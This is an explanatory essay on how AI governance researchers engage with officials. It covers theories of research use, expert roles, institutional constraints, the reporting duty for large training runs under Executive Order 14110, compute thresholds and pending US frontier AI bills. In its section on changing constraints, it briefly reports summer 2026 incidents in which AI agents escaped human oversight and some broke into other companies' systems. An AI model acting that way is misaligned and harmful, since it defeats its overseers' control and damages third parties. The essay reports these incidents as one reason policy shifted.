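# How AI governance research should engage with government: whether contact is needed, the forms it takes and its risks

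## What is AI governance research, and who in government could use it?

AI governance research is the study of how governments, companies and international bodies should steer the development and use of artificial intelligence (AI). It draws on law, economics, political science and computer science, and covers subjects from deepfakes to the possibility that very capable systems escape human control. Many of its intended readers are officials, meaning the ministers, legislators, political staff, civil servants and regulators who make or prepare government decisions. Engagement means any deliberate exchange between researchers and officials, from one email to a year's work inside a department.

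### What the field produces

Matthijs Maas's 2023 literature review, *Advanced AI Governance*, divides AI governance research into work that clarifies the problem, work that identifies who could act and with what levers, and work that argues for particular policies. Maas found the literature on the problem better organised than the literature on concrete proposals. Maas also estimated that the review caught at best about 70% of the work on many questions. An official who relies on a library search will miss some important work, because a good deal of it, Maas notes, is unpublished.

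Problem analysis covers questions such as who makes the chips that AI needs, how fast the systems are improving and what harm they could do. A policy proposal also recommends an action for a named body to take. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) is a typical example. It concerns US Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which set up a classified test of how well AI models carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. The order has the director of the National Security Agency set the test's standard and decide which models meet it. The paper proposes that independent, federally funded research centres check the standard, and it names centres that already hold defence contracts and run secure facilities.

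Other researchers build tools. Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues (2024), in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, define this branch as technical analysis and tools that support the governance of AI. Their catalogue includes ways to verify where a chip is, to let outsiders examine a model without exposing its secrets, and to audit a developer's claims. Officials can use such methods to identify problems that need government action, compare their options, or enforce rules that would otherwise rest on trust. Reuel and colleagues describe many of the tools as hypothetical and do not promise that they can be built.

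Forecasts are a fourth product. They estimate when AI systems will reach some level of ability, or describe how events might unfold if they do. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) includes a chapter, written as a request for proposals, that suggests what agencies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the National Science Foundation could fund. It argues that building forecasting infrastructure that proves unnecessary would cost far less than not having it when it is needed.

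*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* gives a fair idea of who does this research. Its 33 authors come from universities (Stanford, Oxford, MIT), think tanks (the Institute for Progress, the Center for a New American Security), specialist nonprofits (the Centre for the Governance of AI) and companies (Hugging Face and the research arm of Cohere). Companies are in an odd position because they hold much of the technical information and most rules would bind them.

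### Who decides what

How officials can use a finding depends on their office. Legislators pass, amend and block laws and approve spending. Their staff read and draft documents and decide what reaches the legislators. A minister's or president's office sets priorities and can bargain directly with companies. In September 2026, for example, President Trump and six AI firms signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Departments turn priorities into programmes, budgets and, where a statute allows, binding rules. Regulators apply the law to particular firms and may investigate or fine them.

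AI institutes, the government bodies that test and study advanced AI, mostly produce knowledge. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, with over 100 technical staff and priority access to leading models. Its US counterpart is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It is part of NIST, but the Commerce Secretary has invited two White House officials to co-manage it, according to a press report that Reuters relayed in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists tasks that include evaluating models for risks to national security, making voluntary agreements with developers and helping industry write voluntary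 standards. A researcher with a better way to test models should probably start with an institute, but one who wants testing to be compulsory needs someone else in government.

International bodies such as the OECD and the United Nations write principles, gather evidence and bring governments together. Their member states decide whether to turn any of the principles into national law.

The split between executive and legislature matters most for a researcher choosing whom to approach, and it differs between political systems. In the United States, Congress makes laws and has long delegated the detail to agencies. As Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, an agency generally publishes a proposed rule, invites comments from anyone and must consider them before it issues the final version. Agencies can sometimes move faster by using an interim final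 rule, which can take effect before the agency has dealt with comments. The Commerce Department used one in November 2026 to tighten its controls on AI chips, as Dille (2026) reported in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*. Executive Order 14409 shows a limit of executive power. The President could order agencies to build a test and to ask developers for early access to their models, but requiring every developer to take part would, as a rule, need authority from Congress.

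In the UK, ministers set up AISI inside a department in 2023 without needing an Act of Parliament. Parliament would have to legislate to require developers to submit their models. In the meantime, its select committees can take evidence and publish recommendations, which the government answers but need not follow.

In the European Union, different institutions draft and adopt laws. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafted the AI Act and proposed it in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, where the member states' ministers sit, amended it and adopted it in 2024. The Commission's draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots. Those rules were added during the negotiations, so a researcher who cared about them had to reach members of the Parliament and national ministries as well as the Commission.

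### Three ways of using research

In 1979, Carol Weiss, an American scholar of policy research, identified seven things it can mean for policymakers to "use" a study, which AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization* summarises. Later scholars usually work with three kinds of use, and Weiss's seven fit them only loosely.

Instrumental use means that a finding decides a choice. Weiss thought it rare because it requires somebody with authority to face a well-defined decision that depends at least partly on information. The research must also arrive in time, in terms that match the choice, with a clear and well-supported answer that no strong political interest opposes. Executive Order 14409 avoids several of these obstacles because its drafters built the decision around a measurement. A model that crosses the classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government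 then asks a participating developer to hand it over for up to 30 days before the first outside partners get it. The Federation of American Scientists complains that, because the government takes the measurement itself and no outsider checks it, an error in the benchmark would carry over into the decision.

Conceptual use means that research changes how officials see a problem without settling a specific decision. Weiss called this "enlightenment" and believed that most social research influences policy in this way. Carrie Conaway, whose career has spanned research and policy, also thinks conceptual use is far more common than instrumental use. Watermarking is an AI example. A watermark is a signal in a picture or text that software can detect but people cannot perceive, and it lets officials treat deepfakes as a problem of tracing where content came from. By 2024 the idea had appeared in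 documents from the White House, the G7, the UK government and the EU. Yet Reuel and colleagues found it unclear whether the available methods could do what policymakers wanted. Weiss had warned that ideas that reach policy in this way have passed no particular check, so wrong ones get in along with good ones.

Symbolic use means using research to justify a decision already made, or to gain time or prestige for an agency. For example, a minister who has privately ruled out licences for AI developers might quote a study that found licences would be expensive, but would have ignored it if it had found they would be cheap. Real cases are hard to prove because they depend on motive. The nearest measurement comes from US rulemaking in general. Love, whose work Tran and colleagues describe, examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations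 to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments to build a record they can defend in court. But an agency may also have considered a comment honestly and rejected it, so the figure does not measure how often use is symbolic.

How successful the field looks depends largely on how "use" is defined. Someone who counts only instrumental use will conclude that nearly all policy research fails. But conceptual use is so diffuse that almost any researcher can claim some.

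### Why researchers and officials misunderstand each other

Also in 1979, the social scientist Nathan Caplan offered an explanation for why officials never use some research. He argued that researchers and policymakers form "two communities" that have little contact, follow different rules, speak different languages and work for different rewards. The same pattern appears in AI. A university rewards a careful and original paper that took a year, while an official may need a usable answer within days and gets no credit for originality. The two groups can also understand the same word differently. To a machine-learning researcher, "alignment" means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intended, but a trade official may take it to mean making two countries' rules match. Secrecy widens the gap. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing AI models in August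 2026 and had still not published it when CBS News reported on it in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outside researchers had to comment on a document they could not read.

The theory has critics. *Do Policy Makers Use Academic Research?* reports that scholars broadly accept that the supply of academic research far exceeds officials' demand for it, but disagree about why. One difficulty for the theory is that the rewards can change. Engagement and impact will count for 25% of the UK's next national assessment of university research, in 2029, and the result affects how much money a university receives. The Institute for Government's *Government and academia* cites a count of at least 46 university policy engagement bodies in 2022, with more since. With so many bodies, officials who want a clear way into academia now face many overlapping offers and struggle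 to identify the right contact.

AI blurs the boundary between research and government more than most subjects do. AISI's technical staff include former senior people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, so some of the research community already works in government. Caplan's account also does not explain well the cases where an official understands a proposal perfectly but rejects it, which may happen because it would upset an ally, doesn't fit the budget or conflicts with the official's convictions. Weiss saw that once positions have hardened in this way, new evidence seldom changes anyone's mind, and a plainer summary won't help.

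### Four roles for an expert

Researchers who do approach officials have to decide what their role is. In *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the American political scientist Roger Pielke describes four roles, all ideal types. The statements used here to illustrate them are invented and are again about watermarking.

- The pure scientist studies the question and has no wish to engage with policy: "Paraphrasing weakens the signal that a watermark leaves in text."
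- The science arbiter answers a factual question that a decision-maker has asked, here whether a watermark would survive ordinary editing: "It usually survives small corrections, but not a complete rewrite."
- The issue advocate tries to narrow the choice, often to one option: "Parliament should require every large developer to watermark its output."
- The honest broker sets out or widens the range of options: "You could require watermarks, require labels on political advertising only, or fund better detection first. This is what each would cost and what it would miss."

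Pielke regards advocacy as healthy in a democracy and as the role most experts slip into. But Pielke objects to the "stealth issue advocate", who presents a preference as a finding. "The science shows that we must have watermarks" is an example, because no experiment can show how much inconvenience to developers a given reduction in fakes is worth.

According to *Model 7* on the website naturalsciences.ch, Pielke recommends the honest broker over the other roles. In Pielke's own summary, however, a working system needs people in all four roles, and what matters is that experts are open about which one they have taken. Pielke also doubts that one person can act as arbiter or honest broker on a heated subject, because everyone has biases and hardly anyone knows everything relevant. Pielke would prefer to leave both roles to committees. This is a difficulty for a lone researcher who hopes to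 come across as neutral in a half-hour meeting with a minister's adviser.

### The forms that contact takes

The setting shapes which role is possible. A briefing is a meeting or short note that informs an official about an issue or proposes an action. An advisory body is a group of outside experts whom a government or international organisation formally appoints. A secondment places someone temporarily in another organisation, usually while their home employer or a third party pays them. A policy fellowship is a structured programme that selects, trains and often pays experts to work in a government office for a fixed time. A consultation invites the public to comment on a plan or answer an agency's questions. In a CAISSI consultation open until 22 February 2027, NIST asks for comments on draft practices for measuring "uplift", the extra ability people gain from using an AI system. The table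 gives typical cases, but practice varies between countries.

| Form | Duration | Formality | Publicity | Who starts the contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing | An hour, or a note of a few pages | Low | Usually private | Either side |
| Advisory body | Months to years | High, with appointed members and a set task | Reports often public, discussions often private | Government or international organisation |
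| Secondment | Months to a few years | High, with a written agreement between employers | Little public record of the work | Either side, sometimes a funder |
| Policy fellowship | Often about a year | High, with competitive selection | Placements often public, daily work private | The programme, through a call for applicants |
| Consultation | Weeks to a few months | High, with a published notice and a deadline | Mostly public | Government |

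## What goes wrong when proposals ignore how institutions work?

An official who likes a proposal still has to find a way to carry it out. Public bodies face institutional constraints: limits on their legal powers, money, staff, time, information and political support. A researcher who ignores these constraints can be right about the danger and the remedy and still see nothing happen. Ayantola Alayande of the Global Center on AI Governance, reporting on a research summit in Stockholm, blamed this partly on policy summits that exclude legislators and other decision-makers.

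### Seven tests

Suppose a researcher proposes that the government test every very capable AI model for its ability to carry out cyberattacks before the developer releases it. Even if the testing would prevent more harm than it causes, the proposal still has to meet seven conditions.

1. Legal authority. If no statute lets the government demand a model before release, a developer can decline to hand it over.
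2. A body with the mandate. The legislature may have split the power between several agencies, each of which waits for another to move.
3. Money and staff. An agency with five testers can't examine fifty models, however clear its powers are.
4. Access to the needed information. Testers can't ask for a model they don't know about, for instance one that its developer uses only internally.
5. A workable timetable. If testing takes six months and developers replace their models every two, each report describes a product that customers have already stopped using.
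6. Enforcement that survives a court challenge. A company can sue over a fine, and judges may strike down the rule because the agency skipped a step or stretched a statute, even if the testing itself works well.
7. Political support that outlasts an election. A new government can repeal the rule, cut the budget or appoint someone who won't enforce it.

A proposal has to pass all seven tests. If it had an 80% chance on each, and the tests were independent, it would pass all seven only about 21% of the time (0.8 to the power of 7). The true odds are probably better because the tests aren't independent: strong political support tends to bring money and new legal powers. But a proposal can still look fairly practical to its author on every test and be more likely to fail than succeed.

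A proposal's weakness on one test can also undo its success on another. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework that would require a government evaluation before each release of a frontier model (one of the most capable models). The evaluators could not block a release, and if they missed their deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. So the requirement would bind developers only as far as the evaluating agency had the staff and tools to keep up with them.

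### The duty to report large training runs

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, is a real case that went through all seven tests. Section 4.2 required the Secretary of Commerce to make companies report on the most powerful models they were training or planned to train (Federal Register, 2023). Companies had to describe their training runs, the long computations in which a model learns from data, and how they protected them. They also had to report who held the model's weights (the learned numbers needed to run it) and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of a model. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

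Congress had passed no law on frontier AI, so Biden's order took its legal authority from the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law meant to ensure that American industry can supply the country's defence. Lawfare explains that the order used Title VII, which lets the government gather information, but not Title I, which lets it compel companies to do much more. Commerce set out the argument in a proposed rule published in the Federal Register (2024). Section 705 lets the government obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether US industry can support national defence.

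Commerce then had to connect general-purpose AI models with defence. It did so in four steps:

- Manufacturers of aircraft, missile launchers and signals equipment already use AI, and large general models could improve their products, so the government needs to know who can build such models.
- An unreliable model could cause deaths if a weapon depended on it, so the government needs the safety results too.
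- An enemy might disable or manipulate a model, so it needs to know about cybersecurity.
- Enemies might use such models themselves, so it needs to know which dangerous abilities developers have found.

The first step is close to an ordinary industrial survey, which asks what a factory can supply. By the last step, Commerce had moved beyond such questions and was asking about biological weapons and models that copy themselves. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that generally favours free markets, pointed out the contrast between the defence law and the order's wider motives, which included concerns about algorithmic discrimination and job losses.

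The mandate was clearer because presidents had delegated the power to collect information to the Commerce Department, which had passed it to its Bureau of Industry and Security. The bureau already surveyed industries for the armed forces, NASA and others. But the mandate covered only asking questions, and nothing in section 4.2 let the bureau stop or delay a training run.

The paperwork alone seems to require a manageable amount of money and staff. The bureau expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies and to take them 5,000 hours a year in total. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's work. Evaluating the answers is harder, because someone in government has to judge whether a red-team test was any good. Nadia Schadlow's *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* describes the Defense Department's offices for the Act as often understaffed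 and reports limited expertise in other agencies that use it. It mainly covers offices that fund industrial projects, so it is only indirect evidence about a survey team.

### What 10^26 operations means

Access to information was a harder problem. The order applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single elementary calculation such as an addition or a multiplication. (For models trained mainly on biological sequences, the figure was 10^23.) The total for a training run is:

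operations = chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × days × 86,400

Utilisation is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that the run achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip when Biden signed the order, has a theoretical speed of about 10^15 operations a second. At an assumed 40% utilisation, one H100 performs about 3.5 × 10^19 operations a day, so 10^26 operations take about 2.9 million chip-days.

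| Chips | Days to reach 10^26 operations |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 289 |
| 30,000 | 96 |
| 100,000 | 29 |

The separate threshold for clusters was a theoretical 10^20 operations a second, or 100,000 of these chips. A cluster that size would take 11.6 days to reach 10^26 operations at full speed, and 29 days at 40% of full speed. At 40%, a developer with 30,000 chips could therefore cross the threshold for models in about three months without owning a cluster large enough to report.

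An agency could estimate some terms in this formula from outside. It could estimate the number of chips from purchase records, the size of a building and its electricity supply, and manufacturers publish the chips' speed. Utilisation and the number of days the chips spent on a particular model are in the company's own logs. Suppose an official knows that a company ran 50,000 of these chips for 90 days. If all of them worked on one model at 40% utilisation, the total is about 1.6 × 10^26 and the company must report. If half of them were answering customers' questions instead, the training run used about 0.8 × 10^26 and the company does not have to report. The building looks much the same either way, so the reporting duty depended on companies' honesty.

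Even a company that reports honestly needs to know how to count the operations in a training run. Most of the work in training consists of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third, which one engineer might count as one operation and another as two. A run with 0.7 × 10^26 of these steps would be under the threshold by the first method and over it by the second. A short note in the proposed rule settled this by counting each step as two operations.

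A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as hardware and training methods improve. If the company with 10,000 chips switches to 20,000 chips that are each 2.5 times as fast, the time it needs to reach the threshold falls from 289 days to 58. More developers then exceed the threshold, some of them with models that are no longer unusual enough to matter. Better training methods have the opposite effect. Suppose, for illustration, that they halve the computation needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a developer could match the first 10^26 model with 1.25 × 10^25 operations, and would not have to report the new model even if it matters.

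The drafters anticipated this problem and told the Secretary to update the technical conditions regularly. In September 2024 Commerce still judged that the threshold was above "all or virtually all models in use", and it kept 10^26 but revised the definition of a cluster. Some critics opposed compute thresholds altogether, including Hodan Omaar (2024), who wrote *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank. The EU also uses a compute threshold, but it presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk from 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. Legislators also know that thresholds age, and a 2025 Senate bill, whose text is on Congress.wiki, calls for forms of governance that adapt as algorithms become more efficient.

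### From survey to revocation

Commerce met the order's 90-day deadline by sending a compulsory survey on 26 January 2024, day 88, to the companies it had identified. A standing rule took much longer. The bureau published its proposal on 11 September 2024, more than ten months after the order, and took comments until 11 October. Companies would have emailed a notice every quarter covering their plans for the next six months, then answered the bureau's questions within 30 days. The six-month window matters because a developer with 100,000 chips could otherwise start and finish a training run between two quarterly notices.

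The bureau also prepared for a possible court challenge. US law excuses anyone from answering a federal survey that doesn't display a valid control number from the Office of Management and Budget. A researcher designing a reporting scheme would be unlikely to think of this, but a missing number would have given a reluctant company an easy defence. The bureau planned to use an approval it already had for its industrial surveys. The bigger legal question was whether a law about industrial supply covers questions about self-replicating models, and the reporting duty probably didn't last long enough for the courts to answer it. According to Lawfare, Biden's use of the Act makes it harder for a company to argue that the Act doesn't cover AI at all, but doesn't make every demand under it lawful.

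The reporting duty failed for lack of political support. President Trump revoked Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through what the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* identifies as Executive Order 14148. The duty had lasted less than 15 months, and the comment period on the permanent rule had closed only 101 days earlier. The Defense Production Act stayed in force, so the government still had a legal power to ask the questions, but it was no longer under a president's order to do so.

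I don't think a better-informed researcher could have designed a proposal that avoided this failure. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that OpenAI publicly called for licences for powerful models in 2023, and that the federal government later opposed even the states' attempts to regulate frontier AI. The drafters of section 4.2 evidently understood how government works. They found an existing power, gave the job to an office that already ran surveys, and were getting answers within months. But a president can revoke an executive order alone, and a statute, which is much harder to undo, would have needed votes in Congress.

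### Rules that presuppose missing methods

Some proposals fail because nobody knows how to do what they require. In *Position: Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance*, Reuel, Soder and colleagues (2024) looked for such cases in the EU's AI Act, two American documents (Executive Order 14110 and the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights) and two sets of Chinese regulations. They compared what each text required for data, computing power, models and outputs with what researchers could do at the time.

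On computing power, they concluded that there was "no method to verify if a large model is being trained". A company could easily comply with the reporting duty, but it would be hard to catch one that didn't. Researchers had suggested chips that limit or report the number of operations they perform, but this was still a proposal.

Some AI rules have called for things that researchers had no agreed or reliable way to do. The EU's AI Act says that data for high-risk systems should have appropriate statistical properties, with attention to possible bias, but researchers had not agreed on how to measure fairness. Both the EU and the US required tests for dangerous abilities, yet many risks had no test, and it was often unclear how far to trust the tests that did exist. Chinese rules told providers of recommendation algorithms to prevent the spread of "negative information", although no known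 technique could make a model always follow a chosen set of values.

Reuel and colleagues also argue that governments need people with technical expertise. They cite US figures from 2017 showing that fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs went into government, while over 65% went to industry. Their example of why expertise matters is the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Engineers at the Federal Aviation Administration didn't fully understand a piece of flight software, and the authorities classed it as low-risk, so it escaped the closer checks that might have found the fault. Industry pressure and limited resources also contributed.

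All this describes early 2024. Governments have since built a lot, mostly institutions and tests, including the classified test under Executive Order 14409. The order's drafters avoided having to verify training runs by leaving the number of operations out of the threshold. As a result, officials cannot measure anything until a developer voluntarily hands over its model.

Outside checking is growing too, but there may not be enough competent auditors. The newsletter Transformer reported on 4 December 2026 that the White House's SI Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Reuel and colleagues thought in 2024 that there were few competent auditors, and the Institute for Security and Technology notes that the framework it examined would require building a private industry of assessors from scratch. The institute suggests that a government team could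 be faster and more independent, since there are only about five frontier developers.

Progress on verifying training runs is less obvious. Under the 2025 Senate bill, officials would outline proposals for automatic, continuous monitoring of AI hardware, which suggests its drafters didn't think they had a finished method to write into law.

### Eighteen months

Time is the constraint that AI makes most severe, and a bill now before Congress is a good example. On 19 November 2026, two Democrats and a Republican in the House published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act. According to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, the act would require frontier developers to produce safety frameworks and incident reports, with civil penalties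 for violations.

A discussion draft followed within about two weeks. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, the lead article of that issue of Transformer, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) judged it the strongest of the three serious frontier AI bills. The draft would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards. The Commerce Department's testing centre could also require limits on how fast a developer's models gain in ability.

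Hashim and colleagues think the proposal's biggest problem is how long most of it would take to start. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start, which they call "a very, very long wait" given the pace of AI.

Even so, the SAFE AI Act's waiting period probably could not be much shorter. Someone has to write the standards, recruit evaluators whom the companies would also like to hire, and get them working inside several firms. Commerce took more than ten months in 2023 and 2024 just to propose a rule under which at most 15 companies would send emails and answer questions. That earlier duty was signed and revoked in less time than the Act's waiting period. If Congress passed the Act on 1 January 2027, most of it would take effect in July 2028, four months before a presidential election.

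There is therefore a tradeoff between how soon a measure can start and how lasting its political support is. An executive order or a voluntary agreement can start within weeks, but the next president can end it as quickly. A statute lasts longer but takes longer to pass and put into effect. The SAFE AI Act addresses this partly by splitting its provisions so that the emergency power, which needs fewer staff and no finished standards, comes first. Researchers can likewise work out which parts of a proposal an agency could run with its current staff, and put those first.

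### When the constraints change

A good counterargument is that constraints change, sometimes very quickly after a crisis. A researcher studying Washington in early 2025 would have concluded that compulsory federal testing of AI models had no chance, and might sensibly have dropped the subject. But by the end of 2026, members of Congress had written three bills that would let the government block dangerous models.

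Events caused much of this. The Institute for Law & AI recounts that the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat to join a bill that would override state AI laws. Lori Trahan finally agreed, and wrote that she was motivated by the announcement of the cyber abilities of Anthropic's model Mythos. Then, in a series of incidents over the summer, AI agents escaped human oversight, and some broke into other companies' systems. On 15 September, Andrew Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. The next day, a coalition including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) cited the incidents in a letter asking the Senate for binding standards and compulsory independent audits. Hashim and colleagues point out that none of the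 three bills would override stronger state laws, which they call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

When such a window opens, there may be little time to start new research. The law firm Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) describes how the White House pulled a planned order on frontier AI on 21 May 2026, after the President reportedly worried that it would hold American companies back against Chinese ones. The draft would have asked developers to share models with the government for up to 90 days before release, and the signed version asks for up to 30. The signed order is dated 2 June (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026), so officials had 12 days to revise it. An existing estimate of how long a useful cyber evaluation takes could have helped them choose between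 30 days and 90, but 12 days was too short to do the research from scratch.

Policy windows can also close, sometimes because a weak law has passed. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued in October that a draft bill Anthropic was circulating among legislators could forestall stronger regulation later. Even an open window may not produce a law. As of 4 December, Congress had passed none of the three bills, and the SAFE AI Act had one Republican backer.

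How far a proposal can be excused for ignoring a constraint depends on which constraint it is. Political support can change in days. Legal authority and money can follow within months if legislators are frightened enough. But even in a crisis, it takes years to train evaluators or develop a way to check how many operations a data centre has used on one model, so someone has to start before there is any demand.

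The reply therefore supports work on methods that no agency can use yet, such as a chip that reports its own operations without revealing trade secrets. It also supports drafting a statute that Congress would reject today, if the text specifies the agency, the power, the cost and the penalty, and studying how a new regulator might recruit and what it could do in its first 90 days. In each case, the author knows which constraint is in the way and is either working to remove it or counting on it to change. Some who count on a change will be wrong. Work can also become outdated before government is able to use it, and a paper arguing for a particular number of operations will probably become outdated sooner than one on how to verify any number.

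The reply doesn't work for a paper that recommends only that "governments should monitor all large training runs". After a crisis, officials would still have to work out who should do the monitoring, under what law and by what method, and they would have less time to do it. The reply also doesn't help an author who never looked into the constraints. Almost any impractical idea might become practical after a large enough disaster, so an author who relies on this reply should at least be able to name the constraint that has to change and say what could plausibly change it.

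## Does the research need contact with officials to be used?

A researcher can learn about many constraints from statutes, budgets and court rulings without meeting an official. People in AI governance disagree about how much researchers would gain by talking to officials as well. Some think contact is essential to almost all research, while others think it matters for designing a policy but not for the foundational work behind it. Still others think the field already has more research than it can use and should put more people into outreach.

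Only one of the useful experiments, which involved emailing US state legislators, is about AI. The others concern tax reminders, city mailings and policy on children, all of which are politically easier than restricting what AI companies can build.

### Contact as part of the research

People who consider contact essential argue that officials know things nobody writes down. A civil servant may know that a deadline will slip, that the department's lawyers rejected a similar idea two years ago, or that the minister has promised an ally not to create another regulator. Without this knowledge, a researcher can answer the wrong question or finish too late to affect the decision.

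The Institute for Government found in 2026 that universities still struggle to match their evidence to what departments need and to deliver it in time. The Covid pandemic made the timing problem worse, because decision-makers wanted quick summaries of what was known rather than long studies. AI tools may soon produce such summaries faster, but the institute thinks researchers and officials will still need to work closely together to define the right questions and interpret the answers.

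Some legislators want more contact too. In *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, an interview study about state health policy, one participant said "It would be great if academics contacted us more", and hoped that evidence would replace lobbyists as the source of ideas for bills. But legislators have an obvious reason to tell academic interviewers that they value research. The participants also all agreed that the most useful and feasible step was to expand independent research agencies, such as the programme that analyses California's health insurance bills. A legislature with a good agency like this would depend less on individual academics getting in touch.

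### Foundational work without officials

The view that only policy design needs contact with officials came up in a 2023 online exchange about briefing congressional staff. One participant said that some good AI governance research gains little from conversations with policymakers, and gave as examples a survey of best practices for companies developing advanced AI, a proposed method for checking compliance with rules on large training runs, and a survey about the field's intermediate goals. The participant added that much governance research is for AI companies anyway, such as work on how to give outsiders controlled access to a model.

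On this view, whether a chip can prove how many operations it has performed is an engineering question, and officials' opinions don't affect the answer. Officials matter once someone wants to base a policy on the chip, because the author then has to decide which agency receives the chip's reports, under what legal power, and what happens to a company that tampers with them. Most of the seven tests a proposal has to pass concern decisions like these.

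Another participant thought the listed projects were decent but not great, because execution was the constraint on governance and none of the projects helped with it.

A bigger difficulty is that foundational work often depends on a guess about policy. A team that spends three years on a way to count operations is betting that some government will want to count them. Executive Order 14409 selects models by their score on a classified test, so even a perfect count of operations would not help anyone apply its threshold. The team might have learned this by talking to the right official early in 2026. But the order's drafters might have considered a threshold based on operations if a reliable way to verify one had existed. Foundational researchers probably need some contact when they choose a problem, then very little until they have a result.

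### A count of researchers and advocates

In 2025, an advocate with a small Washington group tried to measure the balance between research and outreach in US AI governance. The advocate sorted staff at relevant organisations by job title, relying mainly on the organisations' public websites and partly on LinkedIn. Fellows and policy analysts counted as researchers, and people in government relations, communications or engagement counted as advocates. Managers and support staff were divided between the two groups according to what their organisation did. The totals were 202.5 full-time-equivalent researchers and 55.75 advocates, or about 3.6 researchers for every advocate.

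The advocate thought this was backwards. In the advocate's view, the aim is to change AI developers' incentives, which laws and regulators can do directly. Persuading the government to act is one step removed from that aim, drafting a law is two, commenting on a proposal or suggesting an idea for others to draft is three, and general theory is at least four. Research several steps away has an effect only if other people complete the steps in between, and there may be nobody available to do so.

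The advocate also reported how little some congressional offices knew. In December 2024, at least five were very surprised to hear that existing whistleblower laws didn't cover AI developers. The following April, the director of a district office asked for material explaining what a data centre is. These offices needed someone to explain what was already known, not new research.

Part of the argument compares adding one researcher with adding one advocate. If research helps only by making advocates more effective, its value depends on how many advocates there are. With 55.75 advocates, one more adds about 1.8% to their total output (1 ÷ 55.75), so one more researcher would have to make every advocate 1.8% more effective to do as much good. But even if the existing 202.5 researchers deserved all the credit for the advocates' current effectiveness, each would account for only 0.5% of it on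 average (1 ÷ 202.5). A newcomer would probably add less than that, because earlier researchers will have taken many of the most useful topics.

The conclusion follows if research works only through these advocates, but that is doubtful. Officials read some research themselves, and a good paper can help people in other countries or advocates who start work five years later. If 250 officials and legislative staff also used the research as productively as the advocates did, one more researcher would have to make each user only about 0.3% more effective (1 ÷ 305.75), which the average researcher might well manage.

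The count has other weaknesses. The advocate decided who worked on AI governance by what the post called a snap judgement, and did not publish the list, so readers can't easily check it. Several exclusions matter:

- The advocate left out researchers based in Britain, many of whose papers would be useful in Washington. Adding the 64 at the three British organisations named in the post would raise the ratio to 4.8.
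- The advocate also left out the ten staff of the advocate's own group, which was running out of money after most of the field's large donors had declined to fund it. If all ten were advocates, the ratio would be 3.1.
- Industry lobbyists are missing because the list covered only people who seemed to support some kind of active governance. The count therefore can't show how the field's outreach compares with its opponents'.

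Counting by job title also misses some outreach, since researchers brief officials and some write private memos. The advocate allowed for this by assuming that researchers spend a tenth of their time on outreach and are half as effective at it as professionals, which lowers the ratio to roughly 180 to 65, or 2.8. This is still only a rough guide to the balance in 2025, which the incidents of summer 2026 may have changed.

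### Too few requests

In the 2023 exchange, a participant who had been meeting congressional staff made an earlier version of the same complaint, that the field was overinvested in research and underinvested in outreach. Before GPT-4's release that March, many people feared they would look crazy if they talked to policymakers about human extinction. Those who did talk to government focused mostly on the executive branch and less on Congress.

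The reply was that, until recently, the field had very few concrete requests to make. One participant knew of someone who was gaining influence inside government but left to do research because the field had hardly anything for them to ask the government to do, a problem that more meetings wouldn't have solved.

Participants disagreed about why requests had started to appear. One suggestion was that researchers had finally done enough basic strategy work to know what to ask for, and another was that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had prompted officials to ask for suggestions. Another participant thought that people were mostly sharing ideas they already had. Many of these ideas were still only headings, such as "licensing", with no text that a legislator could put in a bill. Academic authors can avoid definite recommendations or follow them with several reasons they might be wrong, but someone drafting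 a bill has to choose an agency and specify what it must do.

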